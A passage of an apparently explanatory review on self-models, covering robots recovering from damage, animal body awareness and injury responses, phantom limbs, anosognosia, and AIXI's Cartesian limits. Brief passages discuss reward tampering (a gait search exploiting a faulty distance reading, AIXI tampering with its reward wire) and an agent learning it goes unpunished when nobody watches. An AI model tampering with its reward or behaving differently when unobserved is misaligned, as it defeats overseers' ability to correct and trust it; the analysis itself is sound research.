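Whether the corrected map counts as a body model is debatable. After the robot lost its middle left leg, many of the gaits still predicted to work well hardly used that leg, so a person looking at the map might guess which leg was missing. But the same procedure found better gaits on sloping ground, where the map changes although the body does not. The map mixes information about the body with information about the ground, and the software uses it only to rank gaits. The map could not, for example,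 predict where a foot would end up if a joint turned by ten degrees.

The search can also go wrong in a way that resembles tampering. The robot uses an onboard camera to estimate how far it has walked, and when damage made it flip over, the estimate could jump by several metres in either direction. Cully and colleagues therefore set any reading below zero or above two metres to zero. Without that rule, the search could have settled on a gait that flipped the robot onto its back, because that gait had the longest recorded distance. This would be close to corrupting the input to a reward function, even though nothing in the map represents the camera. Developers would also have little time to notice, because a search that starts from a good map may need only a few trials.

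### Networks trained on many bodies

More recent systems can recover without a separate search. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single neural network to control many kinds of randomly generated robots in simulation. Some had two legs, some had four, and some had wheels, and they also differed in properties such as mass, joint limits and motor response. The network received no description of the body it was controlling, so it had to choose its commands from the recent history of sensor readings and earlier commands.

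Each training episode could contain several attempts with the same body, and the network's memory carried over from one attempt to the next. Training maximised the total reward over the episode, so an early fall could be worthwhile if it led to better walking later. A six-layer version of the network can draw on up to 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new body only through its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs.

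The researchers tested the network on simulations of ten commercial and research robots not used in training, with 1,000 environments for each. A score of 1 means the robot made full progress towards its goal. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, was the hardest of the ten.

| Controller | Mean of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
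| Network given each body's geometry, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Simpler recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Separate network trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network that received each body's geometry could remember only 64 time steps. It matched LocoFormer on some four-legged robots but failed almost completely on TRON1. A correct description of the body was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for walking well. However, the two networks also differed in how much they could remember, so the experiment does not establish how much the description and the memory each contributed.

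The same network also controlled physical robots with damage that was not in its training. *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), an account by Skild AI, where Liu, Pathak and Agarwal work, describes a four-legged robot whose lower legs the team cut off. The robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to walk by swinging its thighs more widely. Another robot, with a locked knee, walked on three legs after two or three seconds. A four-legged robot that the team started in an upright position fell, but balanced on the third try with its earlier attempts in memory. The company selected these demonstrations and does not report how often the robots failed.

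LocoFormer may have an implicit self-model. Liu and colleagues recorded the average activation of the network's second layer in 4,096 runs with four variants of a humanoid. The activations were similar during the first second, but by five seconds they had separated into a distinct cluster for each variant. The researchers interpret the clusters as internal models of each body. But different bodies move differently and produce different sensor readings, so activations that reflected only the current gait could also form clusters.

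A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could provide better evidence of whether a controller represents the robot's body. If a probe could identify leg length even when robots with different leg lengths moved in almost the same way, the network would have to contain more than a record of gait. Researchers could also test whether changing that information changed how the robot walked. Until someone runs such tests, inspectors cannot assume that a controller has no information about the body just because it lacks a separate body model.

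### What each approach costs

A robot can also respond to damage by identifying the part that has failed. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* describes a method that compares the robot's motion with simulations of likely damage. Each of the test robot's six legs could have zero to three links left, so there were 4,096 possible bodies. The software detects damage when the robot's body rocks by more than five degrees for two seconds.

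The method identified the right legs in 16 of 18 tests and took about nine and a half minutes per test. It was correct in all 14 tests with two damaged legs but in only two of the four with one damaged leg. In one of the two failures, it correctly detected that leg 3 was missing but also reported a missing link in leg 2, which was healthy. Those two legs move together in the robot's gait, so damage to either affects the body's tilt in a similar way. The method also often got the number of missing links wrong, partly because the experimenters had locked the links out of the way instead of removing them. It only diagnoses the damage, and the researchers left finding a new gait to later work.

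The robot can re-estimate how its body responds instead of identifying the damage. Avtges and colleagues do this for their soft wrist. Adapting the force predictions for a single actuator took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection. Adapting them for the whole wrist took 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing.

The researchers also tested whether the better predictions were useful. A robot arm slid the wrist along a curved surface, guided only by the wrist's force estimates. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After two actuators were damaged, it lost contact and could not finish. With the updated model, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials. A method that searches for a working behaviour could not have provided these force estimates. Updating the model, however, required about six hours of data recorded beforehand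 from intact and damaged actuators, as well as a reference force and the position of each actuator's ends.

Searching for a behaviour fails when short trials are misleading. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that starts each trial from wherever the last one left it. A gait may do well for 0.75 seconds and then deteriorate. Kim's method learns beforehand how gaits hold up over about 12 seconds and uses those records to choose up to ten short trials after the damage. In 108 tasks, Kim compared this method with a search modelled on that of Cully and colleagues, scoring the final gait from 0 to 1 for its speed, direction, energy use and stability.

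Kim's new method scored 0.106 higher than the older style of search but only 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its default gait. The older search therefore ended slightly worse, on average, than not adapting at all, and it produced a very poor final gait in about 10 percentage points more of the tasks. Kim's version of the older search was not an exact copy and chose from 24 gaits instead of about 13,000, so this does not overturn the 2014 results. It does show that a robot can do worse by searching than by keeping its default gait when its trials are short and it has few gaits to choose from. Even with Kim's new method, scores stayed low when the robot had lost a leg or the end of one.

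| Approach | Preparation | Needed after damage | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the damaged part (*Robust Embodied Self-Identification*) | Simulator that can remove links | A short walk and about 9.5 minutes | Confuses legs that move together; finds no gait |
| Re-estimate the dynamics (Avtges and colleagues) | About six hours of recordings | 30–60 seconds of data and a few seconds of computing | Lacks a reference force; damage is unlike any in its examples |
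| Search for a gait (Cully and colleagues) | 40 million simulated gaits | Median of 8 trials and 66 seconds | No stored gait works; short trials mislead |
| Adapt from recent history (Liu and colleagues) | Large-scale training on random bodies | Usually a few seconds of movement | Robot falls before the network has adapted |

The two approaches that got damaged robots walking soonest were the two that never produce a description of the damage. The times can't be used to rank the approaches, though, because the robots and tasks differ.

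### A group of neurons that persists across tasks

While LocoFormer learned from many bodies, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues kept the body fixed and varied the task in their March 2026 work on a self-like group of neurons. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn and hop, repeating the cycle up to 50 times and moving on to the next behaviour when the reward levelled off. Between behaviours, they changed only the reward function and carried over only the controller's weights. As a control, they trained other robots on a single behaviour for the same number of phases.

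To find groups of neurons, the researchers gave the controllers from successive phases the same recorded situations. They linked two neurons if their activations had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that the activations always vary together, whether in the same or opposite directions. Linked neurons formed a group. They called the largest group in each layer the "self" and pooled the remaining active neurons as "task" neurons. In the first layer, the largest group grew to about 80 of the 150 neurons.

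They then paired each neuron with a similar one in the next controller and gave the pair a persistence score, which averages how similar the two neurons' activations are and how similar their relationships with other neurons are. When the robot switched behaviour, the task neurons changed by 16.9 percentage points more than the self group, averaged over 916 switches in ten training runs. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶, but the researchers caution that the switches are not fully independent. The gap's consistency across the ten separate runs is more informative.

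In the robots trained only to walk, the largest group of neurons was much smaller. It was barely more persistent than the other neurons in the first layer and only modestly more persistent in the second. Repeated training on one task therefore does not produce the large, distinctly persistent group that varied training does.

However, part of the gap could come from the pairing step. A neuron in a large group has many near-duplicates, so it is likely to have a close match in the next controller even if its own role has changed. The single-task control does not rule this out, because its largest groups were small.

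The freezing and lesion tests compared the self group with an equal number of task neurons while the robot learned its next behaviour. Freezing the incoming weights did less harm in the self group, but the median advantage over 594 matched pairs was only 1.6%. Lesioning, which scrambled up to 40 neurons per layer, did more harm in the self group, by a median of 0.6% over 504 pairs. When the researchers resampled the data, the effect went in the predicted direction 92.7% of the time for freezing and 91.3% for lesioning. Both figures rose above 99% in a second analysis, which used ranks to adjust for differences in reward between behaviours.

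The freezing result adds little to the persistence score, because freezing weights that would hardly have changed anyway should do little harm. The lesion result is stronger evidence that the group is useful, but the effect is small.

The researchers found the same persistence in a six-legged robot with 18 joints and in a robot arm that learned tasks such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a peg, so the pattern is probably not specific to one body or to walking. But each controller was trained on a single body that never changed, so using three types of robot does not test whether the group encodes the body.

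### Body or shared skill

Whatever persists across walking, turning and hopping may not encode the robot's body. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues argue that it should, because the agent itself is the only thing common to all the tasks. But the tasks also shared the same flat ground and gravity, and all three require the robot to coordinate its legs and, in practice, to stay upright. A group of neurons that produced a useful leg rhythm would persist across all three, even if it contained no information about the length or weight of a leg.

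The single-task control fits both explanations. The walking-only robot had the same body as the others but did not develop a large persistent group. If the group encodes the body, this may be because a controller with only one task does not need to represent the body separately from the task. If the group is a shared skill, the walking-only robot had no other behaviours that could share it. The arm results are weak evidence for a shared skill, because the size of the persistent group varied with the set of tasks although the arm stayed the same. They aren't decisive, since different tasks may require information about different parts of the arm.

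An experiment that changed the body could separate the two explanations, but simply shortening a leg and watching the neurons would not be enough. A shorter leg also changes which movements work, so a group that held only motor skills would have to change too. A better experiment would have three parts:

1. Train one controller on all three behaviours with many leg lengths, and give it enough memory to infer the current length from its own movement. A controller that only ever has one body can build the leg length into its weights as a constant, which a probe could not detect.
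2. Compare a shorter leg with a slope or slippery floor that reduces the reward by the same amount. If the persistent group encodes the body, its activations should change more with the leg than with the ground. If it holds shared skills, the two changes should affect it about equally.
3. Copy the group's activations from a run with long legs into a run with short legs, at matching points in the gait. If the group encodes leg length, the robot should start to step as though its legs were long. If it does not, the robot might stumble or carry on as before, but its steps should show no consistent shift towards those of a long-legged robot.

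Jhunjhunwala and colleagues left damage and changes of body to future work. LocoFormer would suit this experiment because its training already varies the body and its activations differ from one body to another.

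## How animals and people represent their bodies and injuries

Researchers can shorten a simulated robot's leg and copy activations from one run into another, but they can't do this with a rat. They usually change the animal's surroundings instead of its body, so that whether an action works depends on the animal's size or weight. An animal that chooses correctly before trying anything has probably used some information about its body, but a rule about the surroundings alone can often produce the same choices.

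### Holes that are large enough

Khvatov, Ganza and colleagues (2024), in *Wistar Male Rats (Rattus norvegicus domestica) Are Aware of Their Dimensions*, placed six rats, one at a time, in a box with food behind a partition. The partition had three holes, which the researchers changed between trials. In each rat's 24 test trials, the only passable hole was a circle or square 50 mm across. The other two were slots 150 mm long and 20 mm wide, each with about one and a half times the area of the circle, so a rat that chose the largest opening would fail. In another 48 trials, two large holes were passable and a small one was not, so a rat that always chose the smallest hole, or the odd one out, would fail.

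The researchers noted which hole a rat's nose came near before its whiskers touched the partition. In 97 of the 144 test trials, the rat went straight to the passable hole and through it. Random choice would have produced about 48 such trials. In the other 47, the rat went to a slot first but usually moved on to another hole, and it tried to enter the slot only seven times. These errors did not become rarer over the series, which the researchers take as a sign that the rats were not learning a rule during the test. With so few errors, though, a decline would have been hard to detect.

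In *Body Size Awareness and Modular Self-Representation in Reedfish* (Khvatov, 2025), eight reedfish took a nearly identical test. Reedfish are long, bottom-dwelling fish whose close relatives have very poor eyesight. The passable hole was 17 mm across and the slots were 7 mm wide. The fish first approached the three holes at random, but when they put their snouts into one, it was almost always the passable one. Khvatov infers that they judge a hole at close range by touch and water movement, but the experiment blocked neither sense and the video scoring was not blind. A fish that can feel the edges of a hole with its head hardly needs a stored estimate of its own size. The rats' first approaches are better evidence of a stored estimate, because they came before any contact.

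However, a simple rule would explain the success of both species. Every impassable hole in the rat experiment was 20 mm across at its narrowest, and every passable hole was at least 50 mm. A rat could have succeeded by avoiding 20 mm gaps without comparing them with its own body. The rats rarely tried a slot, so they had little chance to learn this rule by failing during the test, but they might have learned something like it earlier in life. All the rats weighed between 400 and 420 grams at the start, so the researchers could not check whether larger rats rejected holes that smaller rats accepted.

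Dogs vary much more in size, and researchers can scale the openings to each dog. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2019), in *That dog won't fit*, used one adjustable opening and timed how quickly dogs approached it. Starić, Arnauer and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, object that a dog's approach time at a single door also depends on how eager it is to reach its owner on the other side. They gave 49 pet dogs a choice of two openings in a fence with food behind it. For each dog, a small opening was impassable, a medium one was just big enough, and a large one left room to spare.

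| Choice | First attempt at the larger opening, low wide openings | First attempt at the larger opening, tall narrow openings |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or small | 97% | 81% |
| Large or medium | 40% | 52% |

The dogs showed a clear preference in their first attempts only when one of the openings was too small for them. A dog that simply preferred bigger openings should have favoured the larger one in both rows. The difference between the medium and large openings was harder to see, though, because the large opening was only one and a half times the size of the medium one, while the medium opening was twice the size of the small one. The dogs also ended up walking through the large opening more often than the medium one. Like the reedfish, they mostly approached at random and made their choice close to the fence.

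A stricter test would change the animal's size and keep the openings the same. For example, researchers could put a padded vest on a dog and see whether it starts to avoid openings it used before.

### Standing on the mat it is trying to lift

An animal's weight can also get in its way. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that small children asked to hand over a blanket they are sitting on will pull at it and eventually give up. Children usually start to get off the blanket at 18 to 24 months. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues adapted this task for dogs in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* (2021). Each dog stood on a small mat while its owner asked for a toy. In the main test, the researchers fixed the toy to the mat, so the dog could not lift it without stepping off. In the main control, they fixed the toy to the ground, so the dog could not lift it either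 but had no reason to leave the mat.

| Condition | Dogs that left the mat in the first trial |
|---|---|
| Loose toy | 5 of 49 |
| No toy, experimenter tugs the mat | 5 of 49 |
| Toy fixed to the ground | 14 of 32 |
| Toy fixed to the mat | 27 of 32 |

The control with the toy fixed to the ground makes it unlikely that dogs left the mat out of frustration alone. An earlier elephant study lacked this control because the researchers had no object that an elephant could not move. When the toy was fixed to the mat, the dogs more often walked off with it still in their mouths, and many then tried to give the toy and mat to their owner. This suggests they had not given up on the task.

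The tugged mat was meant to test whether dogs left the mat only because they disliked feeling it move. It probably rules that out, but it doesn't rule out trial and error, because a dog whose mat is tugged is not pulling on anything. A dog that pulls on the toy and feels the mat press up against its paws might shift its weight, notice that the toy gives a little, and continue until it is off the mat. This could take only a few seconds and would not require the dog to represent its weight beforehand.

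A dog holding a toy that is fixed to the ground also has to stay close to the mat. The researchers therefore separately measured when the dogs' hind feet left the mat, which they were free to do in either condition. Over all four trials, the hind feet left sooner when the toy was fixed to the mat. The difference was not significant in the first trials, where learning could have had the least effect.

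### Mirror tests and separate abilities

The best-known test of self-recognition uses a mirror. In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup put marks on animals' faces that they could see only in a mirror. Chimpanzees used the mirror to touch the marks, but macaques did not. Toddlers in Western countries generally start to recognise themselves at 18 to 24 months. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* (Khvatov, 2026), a review and proposal, describes several problems with using this test for all animals. It depends on vision, requires a body that can reach the mark, and assumes that the animal cares about the mark. Dogs fail it, but smell matters more to them than appearance. Tests with holes and mats give the animal a practical reason to take its body into account.

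Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas*, gave both kinds of task to 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a Dutch zoo. The apes had hand-sized mirrors for two weeks, and clear plastic pieces of the same shape for the week before and the week after. The researchers looked for apes that touched or groomed themselves while watching their reflection, and did not use a mark test. They saw this behavior 27 times, 26 of them in two chimpanzees. One of the two, Erika, used the mirror to inspect an abscess on her nose and try to drain it. The other instance was brief and came from a gorilla, and the researchers considered it too little to demonstrate self-recognition.

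In the second task, the apes had to lift the lid of a box and hold it open to get food. When the box was on top of a pole, an ape had to climb onto the lid to reach it and then move aside while lifting it. The success rate was 98% for chimpanzees and 97% for gorillas. When the box hung from ropes, the apes sat on it less than on a similar box with a hole in the top, which they could use from any position. They may have been trying not to block the lid with their own bodies, which would be better evidence of a body representation than stepping off after a failed attempt. But they had already practised with the box on the ground, they could watch each other, and they could feel the lid push against them.

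The apes' scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. If both tasks measured the same ability, apes that did well on one should tend to do well on the other. However, only two apes clearly recognised themselves and nearly all the apes did very well with the box, so the scores varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Vanhooland and colleagues make the same point and suggest using a harder box task.

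Khvatov proposes that self-representation consists of several partly independent modules, each a set of processes that work together on one kind of problem. A module need not occupy a separate part of the brain. The candidate modules represent whether the body fits through a space, how its weight affects supports and objects, which events the animal's own actions cause, what the animal looks like, and which smells or sounds are its own. Each species could have a different combination, depending on its senses and way of life. The evidence is strongest for body size and weight.

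Under the proposal, adjusting before a failure is also stronger evidence than correcting afterwards, and success on first trials and with new arrangements is stronger evidence than success after practice. The test should also show that the choice depends on the individual animal's own body. By these standards, the timing of the rats' early choices is good evidence, but the experiment did not show that the choices depended on each rat's size. The dogs' behaviour on the mat could be a correction after a failed pull.

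Dogs that pass the mat test and fail the mirror test fit the modular account, but the same results could occur if both tests relied on a single ability and dogs found the mirror test harder or less interesting. Better evidence would be one group of animals that passes a body test and fails a mirror test and another group that does the reverse, with the senses and rewards matched as closely as possible. The apes do not provide this, because the two that recognised themselves could also open the box.

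### Tending a wound

Injured animals often direct their behaviour at the damaged part of their body. Interpreting this behaviour requires distinguishing a located damage signal from a body model and from pain. A located damage signal indicates only that there is harm at a particular place, whereas pain is an unpleasant experience. A car's tyre-pressure warning can identify the front left tyre without containing a model of how the car steers with a flat, and nobody thinks the car feels pain. Biologists call the detection of harmful stimuli nociception, and it can occur without pain.

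In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues touched one antenna of each of 30 bumblebees with a probe heated to 65 °C. They touched another 28 bees with an unheated probe and left a third group untouched. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed that antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other antenna for 0.8 seconds. For the unheated probe, the averages were 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the full 25 minutes, bees in both touched groups groomed the touched antenna more than the other, and heat made no difference. The response to heat was brief, but the bees directed it at the antenna that had been heated. Many earlier writers had claimed that insects never direct such responses at the affected body part.

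In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* (Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues, 2022), the researchers injected one arm of each cuttlefish with acetic acid and measured how long the animal touched the injection site with its other arms. A stronger dose led to more of this grooming. Every animal injected with acid alone groomed for longer than every animal that also received the local anaesthetic lidocaine at the same spot. The groups had only five or six animals each, and the paper gives the total number of animals as 35 in one place and 41 in another. If some animals took part twice, the groups were not fully independent.

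The evidence from prawns is more mixed. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* (Barr and Elwood, 2024) reports an experiment from 2006–07 with four groups of 18 prawns. The researchers brushed one eyestalk of each prawn with seawater or the local anaesthetic benzocaine, then five minutes later with seawater or caustic soda. Caustic soda made the prawns pick at the treated eyestalk with their claws, and benzocaine beforehand reduced this somewhat. But benzocaine was also an irritant. It made 32 of 36 prawns flick their tails to escape, which none did after seawater, and made them pick at the eyestalk. The weaker response to caustic soda might therefore be partly due to the earlier irritation rather than numbness. When other researchers tried to repeat an earlier version of the experiment on the antennae of three different crustacean species, they found that neither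 caustic soda nor anaesthetic affected grooming.

Lidocaine reduces how much a cuttlefish grooms an injection site. The drug blocks nerve signals where it is injected, so the drop shows that the grooming depended on a signal from that spot. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the grooming demonstrates awareness of the damage, but it would drop in the same way whether or not the cuttlefish felt anything.

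An animal may need some form of body model to reach the right spot on its body, because its limbs change position as it moves. But it can reach the right spot without using its brain. Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman reported in 1980 that a frog whose spinal cord they had separated from its brain could still wipe an irritant off its foreleg with a hind leg. When they moved the foreleg, the frog aimed the wipe at the new position. Gibbons and colleagues argue that precise grooming may need a brain, because older studies of animals with severed spinal cords showed only roughly aimed movements. The 1980 experiment weakens that argument. Gibbons and colleagues also point out that a bee's antenna sends its signals directly to the brain, but a response can involve the brain without any feeling.

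Grooming might also weaken the signal from an injury. Rubbing a bumped toe makes it hurt less without repairing it, and one theory is that touch signals inhibit pain signals in the spinal cord. Nobody knows whether anything similar happens in cuttlefish. If it does, their grooming would work partly by reducing the signal instead of treating the damage, a little like rats pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains. An animal could learn this by trial and error without representing the nerves involved, just as a cleaning robot could learn to cover its camera without representing the camera.

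### Lasting sensitivity in injured ants

A brief response to injury might be a reflex, so researchers also look for changes that last. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) tested black garden ants for allodynia, a response to stimuli that are normally harmless, and hyperalgesia, a stronger response to stimuli that are normally painful. They cut off the end of one leg in 100 ants, burned the same part in another 100, and only handled the leg in a third 100. After 20 minutes, 24 hours and 96 hours, they put the ants on a plate and raised its temperature in steps from 30 to 42 °C. In a separate test, uninjured ants preferred 32 °C to room temperature but avoided 38 °C.

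| Group, after 96 hours | Temperature at which walking speed rose | Temperature at which time spent moving rose |
|---|---|---|
| Handled only | 38 °C | 40 °C |
| Leg end cut off | 36 °C | 38 °C |
| Leg end burned | 40 °C | 38 °C |

By both measures, the ants with a cut leg responded at a temperature one step lower than the uninjured ants. The burned ants gave contradictory results, probably because the burn also impaired their walking. By 96 hours, 30 of them had died, compared with 13 of the uninjured ants and 15 of those with a cut leg. Evidence for hyperalgesia was weaker, since the speed of the ants with a cut leg increased more steeply with heat after 24 hours but not after 96 hours.

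Each temperature in the table is the lowest at which that group's activity differed significantly from its own baseline. A lower temperature for one group than another does not by itself show a significant difference between the groups. The researchers tested the ants in groups of five without marking them, so they could not follow individual ants over time.

Sensitivity of this kind does not require a body model. Vorjans and colleagues describe earlier work on fruit flies in which losing a leg led to the death of nerve cells that normally dampen the escape response. For three weeks afterward, the flies tried to escape mild heat more readily. The ants also responded with faster movement of the whole body, which does not show whether an ant represents which leg is damaged. Bumblebee grooming does show a location, but it lasts only a couple of minutes.

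Neither experiment establishes pain, and neither research group thinks it does. Gibbons and colleagues use a list of eight indicators of pain, such as having damage sensors, learning from harmful experiences and trading off harm against reward. They count self-protective behaviour as another indicator that bees, ants and their relatives have met, bringing the total to five. Engineers could build a robot that met several of the indicators without anyone concluding that it felt pain. The indicators are stronger evidence of pain in animals, because animals share an evolutionary history and many features of their nervous systems with humans, but how much stronger is disputed.

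### Phantom limbs

Because people can report what they feel, researchers can study cases where a person's experience does not match their body. Most people who lose an arm or leg continue to feel it. This phantom limb may itch or hurt, and may seem to move or be stuck in one position, even though the person knows it is gone. Pain in a missing hand cannot come from present damage to the hand, so where a person feels pain depends at least partly on how the nervous system represents the body.

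For decades, many neuroscientists thought the brain's map of the body reorganised itself extensively after an amputation. In 1991, Tim Pons and colleagues reported on macaques that had lost sensation from one arm about 12 years earlier. The part of the brain that had once responded to the arm now responded to touch on the face. In 1995, Herta Flor and colleagues found that people with more phantom pain after an arm amputation tended to have a larger shift in where the brain responded to touch on the lip. Both teams examined the brain only after the loss, so they had to infer what the map had been like before.

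Hunter Schone, Tamar Makin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025). They scanned three adults before a planned arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants moved their fingers and lips during the scans, and after the amputation they tried to move their phantom fingers. The activity patterns for the hand stayed much the same after the amputation, and the lip region did not expand into the hand region.

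The participants knew the arm was gone, but the brain's map of the hand was largely unchanged. A robot with the T-Resilience algorithm similarly finds a new way to walk while keeping its simulation of the undamaged body. The comparison has limits, because the brain's unchanged map may not be an error. When people try to move a phantom hand, muscles in the remaining part of the arm often contract, and the cut nerves can still send signals. The map may store how to control and sense a hand without representing whether the hand is there.

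Three people are enough to show that extensive reorganisation does not always follow amputation, but too few to show how common stability is. If only 37% of amputees had stable maps, all three people in a random sample would still have them about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The participants were also not a random sample, because they had planned amputations and could take part in scans for years. People who lose an arm suddenly in an accident might differ. This kind of imaging could also miss changes in small groups of neurons, so the result does not contradict every finding from electrodes in monkeys.

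This suggests that removing a component from an artificial agent may not remove the agent's information about it. A probe could therefore find that a network represents a sensor or motor that is no longer connected.

### Patients who do not recognise their paralysis

Some people with a serious impairment do not recognise that they have it, a condition called anosognosia. The best-studied form follows a stroke, usually in the right half of the brain, that paralyses the left side of the body. When asked to raise the left arm, the patient may say it has gone up when it has not moved. The condition often fades within days or weeks but lasts much longer in some patients.

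One explanation is that the stroke has damaged the brain's ability to detect prediction errors. When a person intends to move, the brain predicts how the movement will feel and look, then compares the prediction with signals from the body. If this comparison fails, the prediction may go uncorrected, so the patient experiences the intended movement as a real one. More information from the arm would then not help much, because the fault is in how the brain uses it.

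Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested part of this explanation in 2008 with eight paralysed stroke patients, four of whom had anosognosia. They positioned a realistic rubber hand to look like the patient's own left hand. They then asked the patient to raise it, or said that someone else would raise it or that it would stay still. The patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it. The other four did not show this pattern. This fits the idea that the patients' predictions overrode what they saw. However, with four patients in each group, differences in attention or in the exact location of the stroke could also have affected the result.

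In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues also described a patient who had denied her paralysis but recognised it as soon as she watched a video of herself. She may have been able to recognise it because she was seeing herself from the outside and after the event, when she was not trying to move. A single case is not enough to separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the delay, or to show how often a video would help.

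In a larger study from 2019, Valentina Pacella and colleagues compared brain scans from 174 patients with strokes in the right half of the brain. Anosognosia was associated with damage to connections in three networks, which contribute to monitoring movement, directing attention, and relating new information to emotion and beliefs about oneself. A failed comparison between predicted and actual movement may therefore be only part of the cause. The large sample makes the association more reliable, but a scan of the damage can't show what each network was doing when a patient said that the arm had moved.

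Phantom limbs and anosognosia are different ways for a self-model to be out of date. People with a phantom limb usually know that the limb is missing and can allow for the mismatch, whereas patients with anosognosia do not recognize their impairment because the damage affects their ability to detect it. A machine that monitors its own condition, including a language model with degraded weights, could fail in the same way as these patients. Its report that everything is working is therefore weak evidence unless it can be checked against measurements that do not depend on the damaged part.

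## Formal models of agents that are part of the world they act in

A patient with anosognosia fails to notice a fault in their own body despite clear evidence. Some formal agents have a more basic limitation, because none of the hypotheses they consider includes the machinery that produces their choices.

### AIXI and its place outside the world

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It interacts with its environment in the same loop as a reinforcement learner, and each observation and the reward that comes with it form a percept. AIXI chooses its actions as follows:

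1. It considers every computer program that could be the environment, meaning every program that takes actions as input and produces percepts as output.
2. It gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. It drops the programs whose output contradicts the percepts so far.
4. It uses the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights, to predict the total reward of every possible plan up to a fixed horizon.
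5. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process with the new percept.

The value of a history h, meaning everything that has happened so far, is

V(h) = max over a of Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(h, a, e)]

where a is an action, e is a percept, r is the reward in that percept, and ξ is the probability that the weighted mixture of programs gives to the percept. Suppose only two programs still fit the history, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. Turning left earns a reward of 1 according to the shorter program and nothing according to the longer one, while turning right earns 0.5 according to both. AIXI expects 0.8 from turning left, so it turns left. If no reward arrives, it drops the shorter program.

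No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will eventually output. AIXI's hypotheses include only things that programs can compute, so AIXI itself is not among them.

AIXI is a Cartesian agent, named after René Descartes's separation of mind and body. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the Cartesian assumption as the agent having a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. Each program that AIXI considers as a model of its environment takes AIXI's actions as input from outside. AIXI can still learn a great deal about the hardware it runs on. It could find the wire that carries its reward, and an action that changes the signal, without ever representing the wire as part of itself. Knowing what an action does to the reward can be enough to tamper with the reward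 channel.

### The anvil argument

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil" on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive that an outside event could change its own computation. The encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem* on LessWrong, the forum where the remark appeared, quotes this reason. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) develops the argument as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI.

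Suppose a computer running AIXI controls a robot whose camera shows the computer, and AIXI learns enough physics to predict that an anvil would flatten the computer. Every program AIXI considers must specify where actions enter the simulated world and where percepts come out. Flattening the computer changes what happens at those two places, but it does not stop the supply of actions, which come from outside the program. AIXI can therefore predict the computer's destruction and still expect to keep choosing actions.

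AIXI's predictions about what it will see next depend on its experience. Bensinger suggests that an agent that has noticed dirt on its lens might expect a clearer view once the camera is out of the way. A defender of AIXI can answer that the simplest prediction is a black image and no reward, which would be reason enough to leave the anvil alone. Bensinger replies that a program predicting permanent blankness needs extra code to specify when the blankness starts, and nothing in AIXI's past supports that code. The two sides therefore disagree about which predictions are simplest after an event unlike any before it. Bensinger's argument shows that AIXI has no guaranteed reason to protect its hardware, but it doesn't prove that AIXI would destroy it.

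### Learning from near misses

Perhaps engineers could teach AIXI to be careful, as parents teach children, by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. They could then rely on it to generalise to dangers it has not met.

Bensinger objects that punishing AIXI teaches it what its supervisors will punish, which is different from what would destroy it. If a person delivers the punishments by pressing a button, AIXI will learn to predict that person, and it may learn that it isn't punished for going near a cliff when nobody is watching. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, so punishing it for being there would make it useless. Very large punishments might work, but the agent would then act mostly to avoid them.

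Training that interferes with the hardware avoids part of this objection, because the evidence no longer depends on a supervisor's opinion. Bensinger's imaginary defender proposes holding a magnet to one component and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. The LessWrong entry mentions a related proposal to redefine how AIXI treats past actions it would not have chosen. In one version, the agent recalculates from its percepts what it would have done at each step and compares this with the movements it sees its body make. When engineers disturb the processor, the calculated and observed movements differ, and programs that describe how the processor affects movement gain weight. The agent could then predict that an anvil would permanently disrupt its movements.

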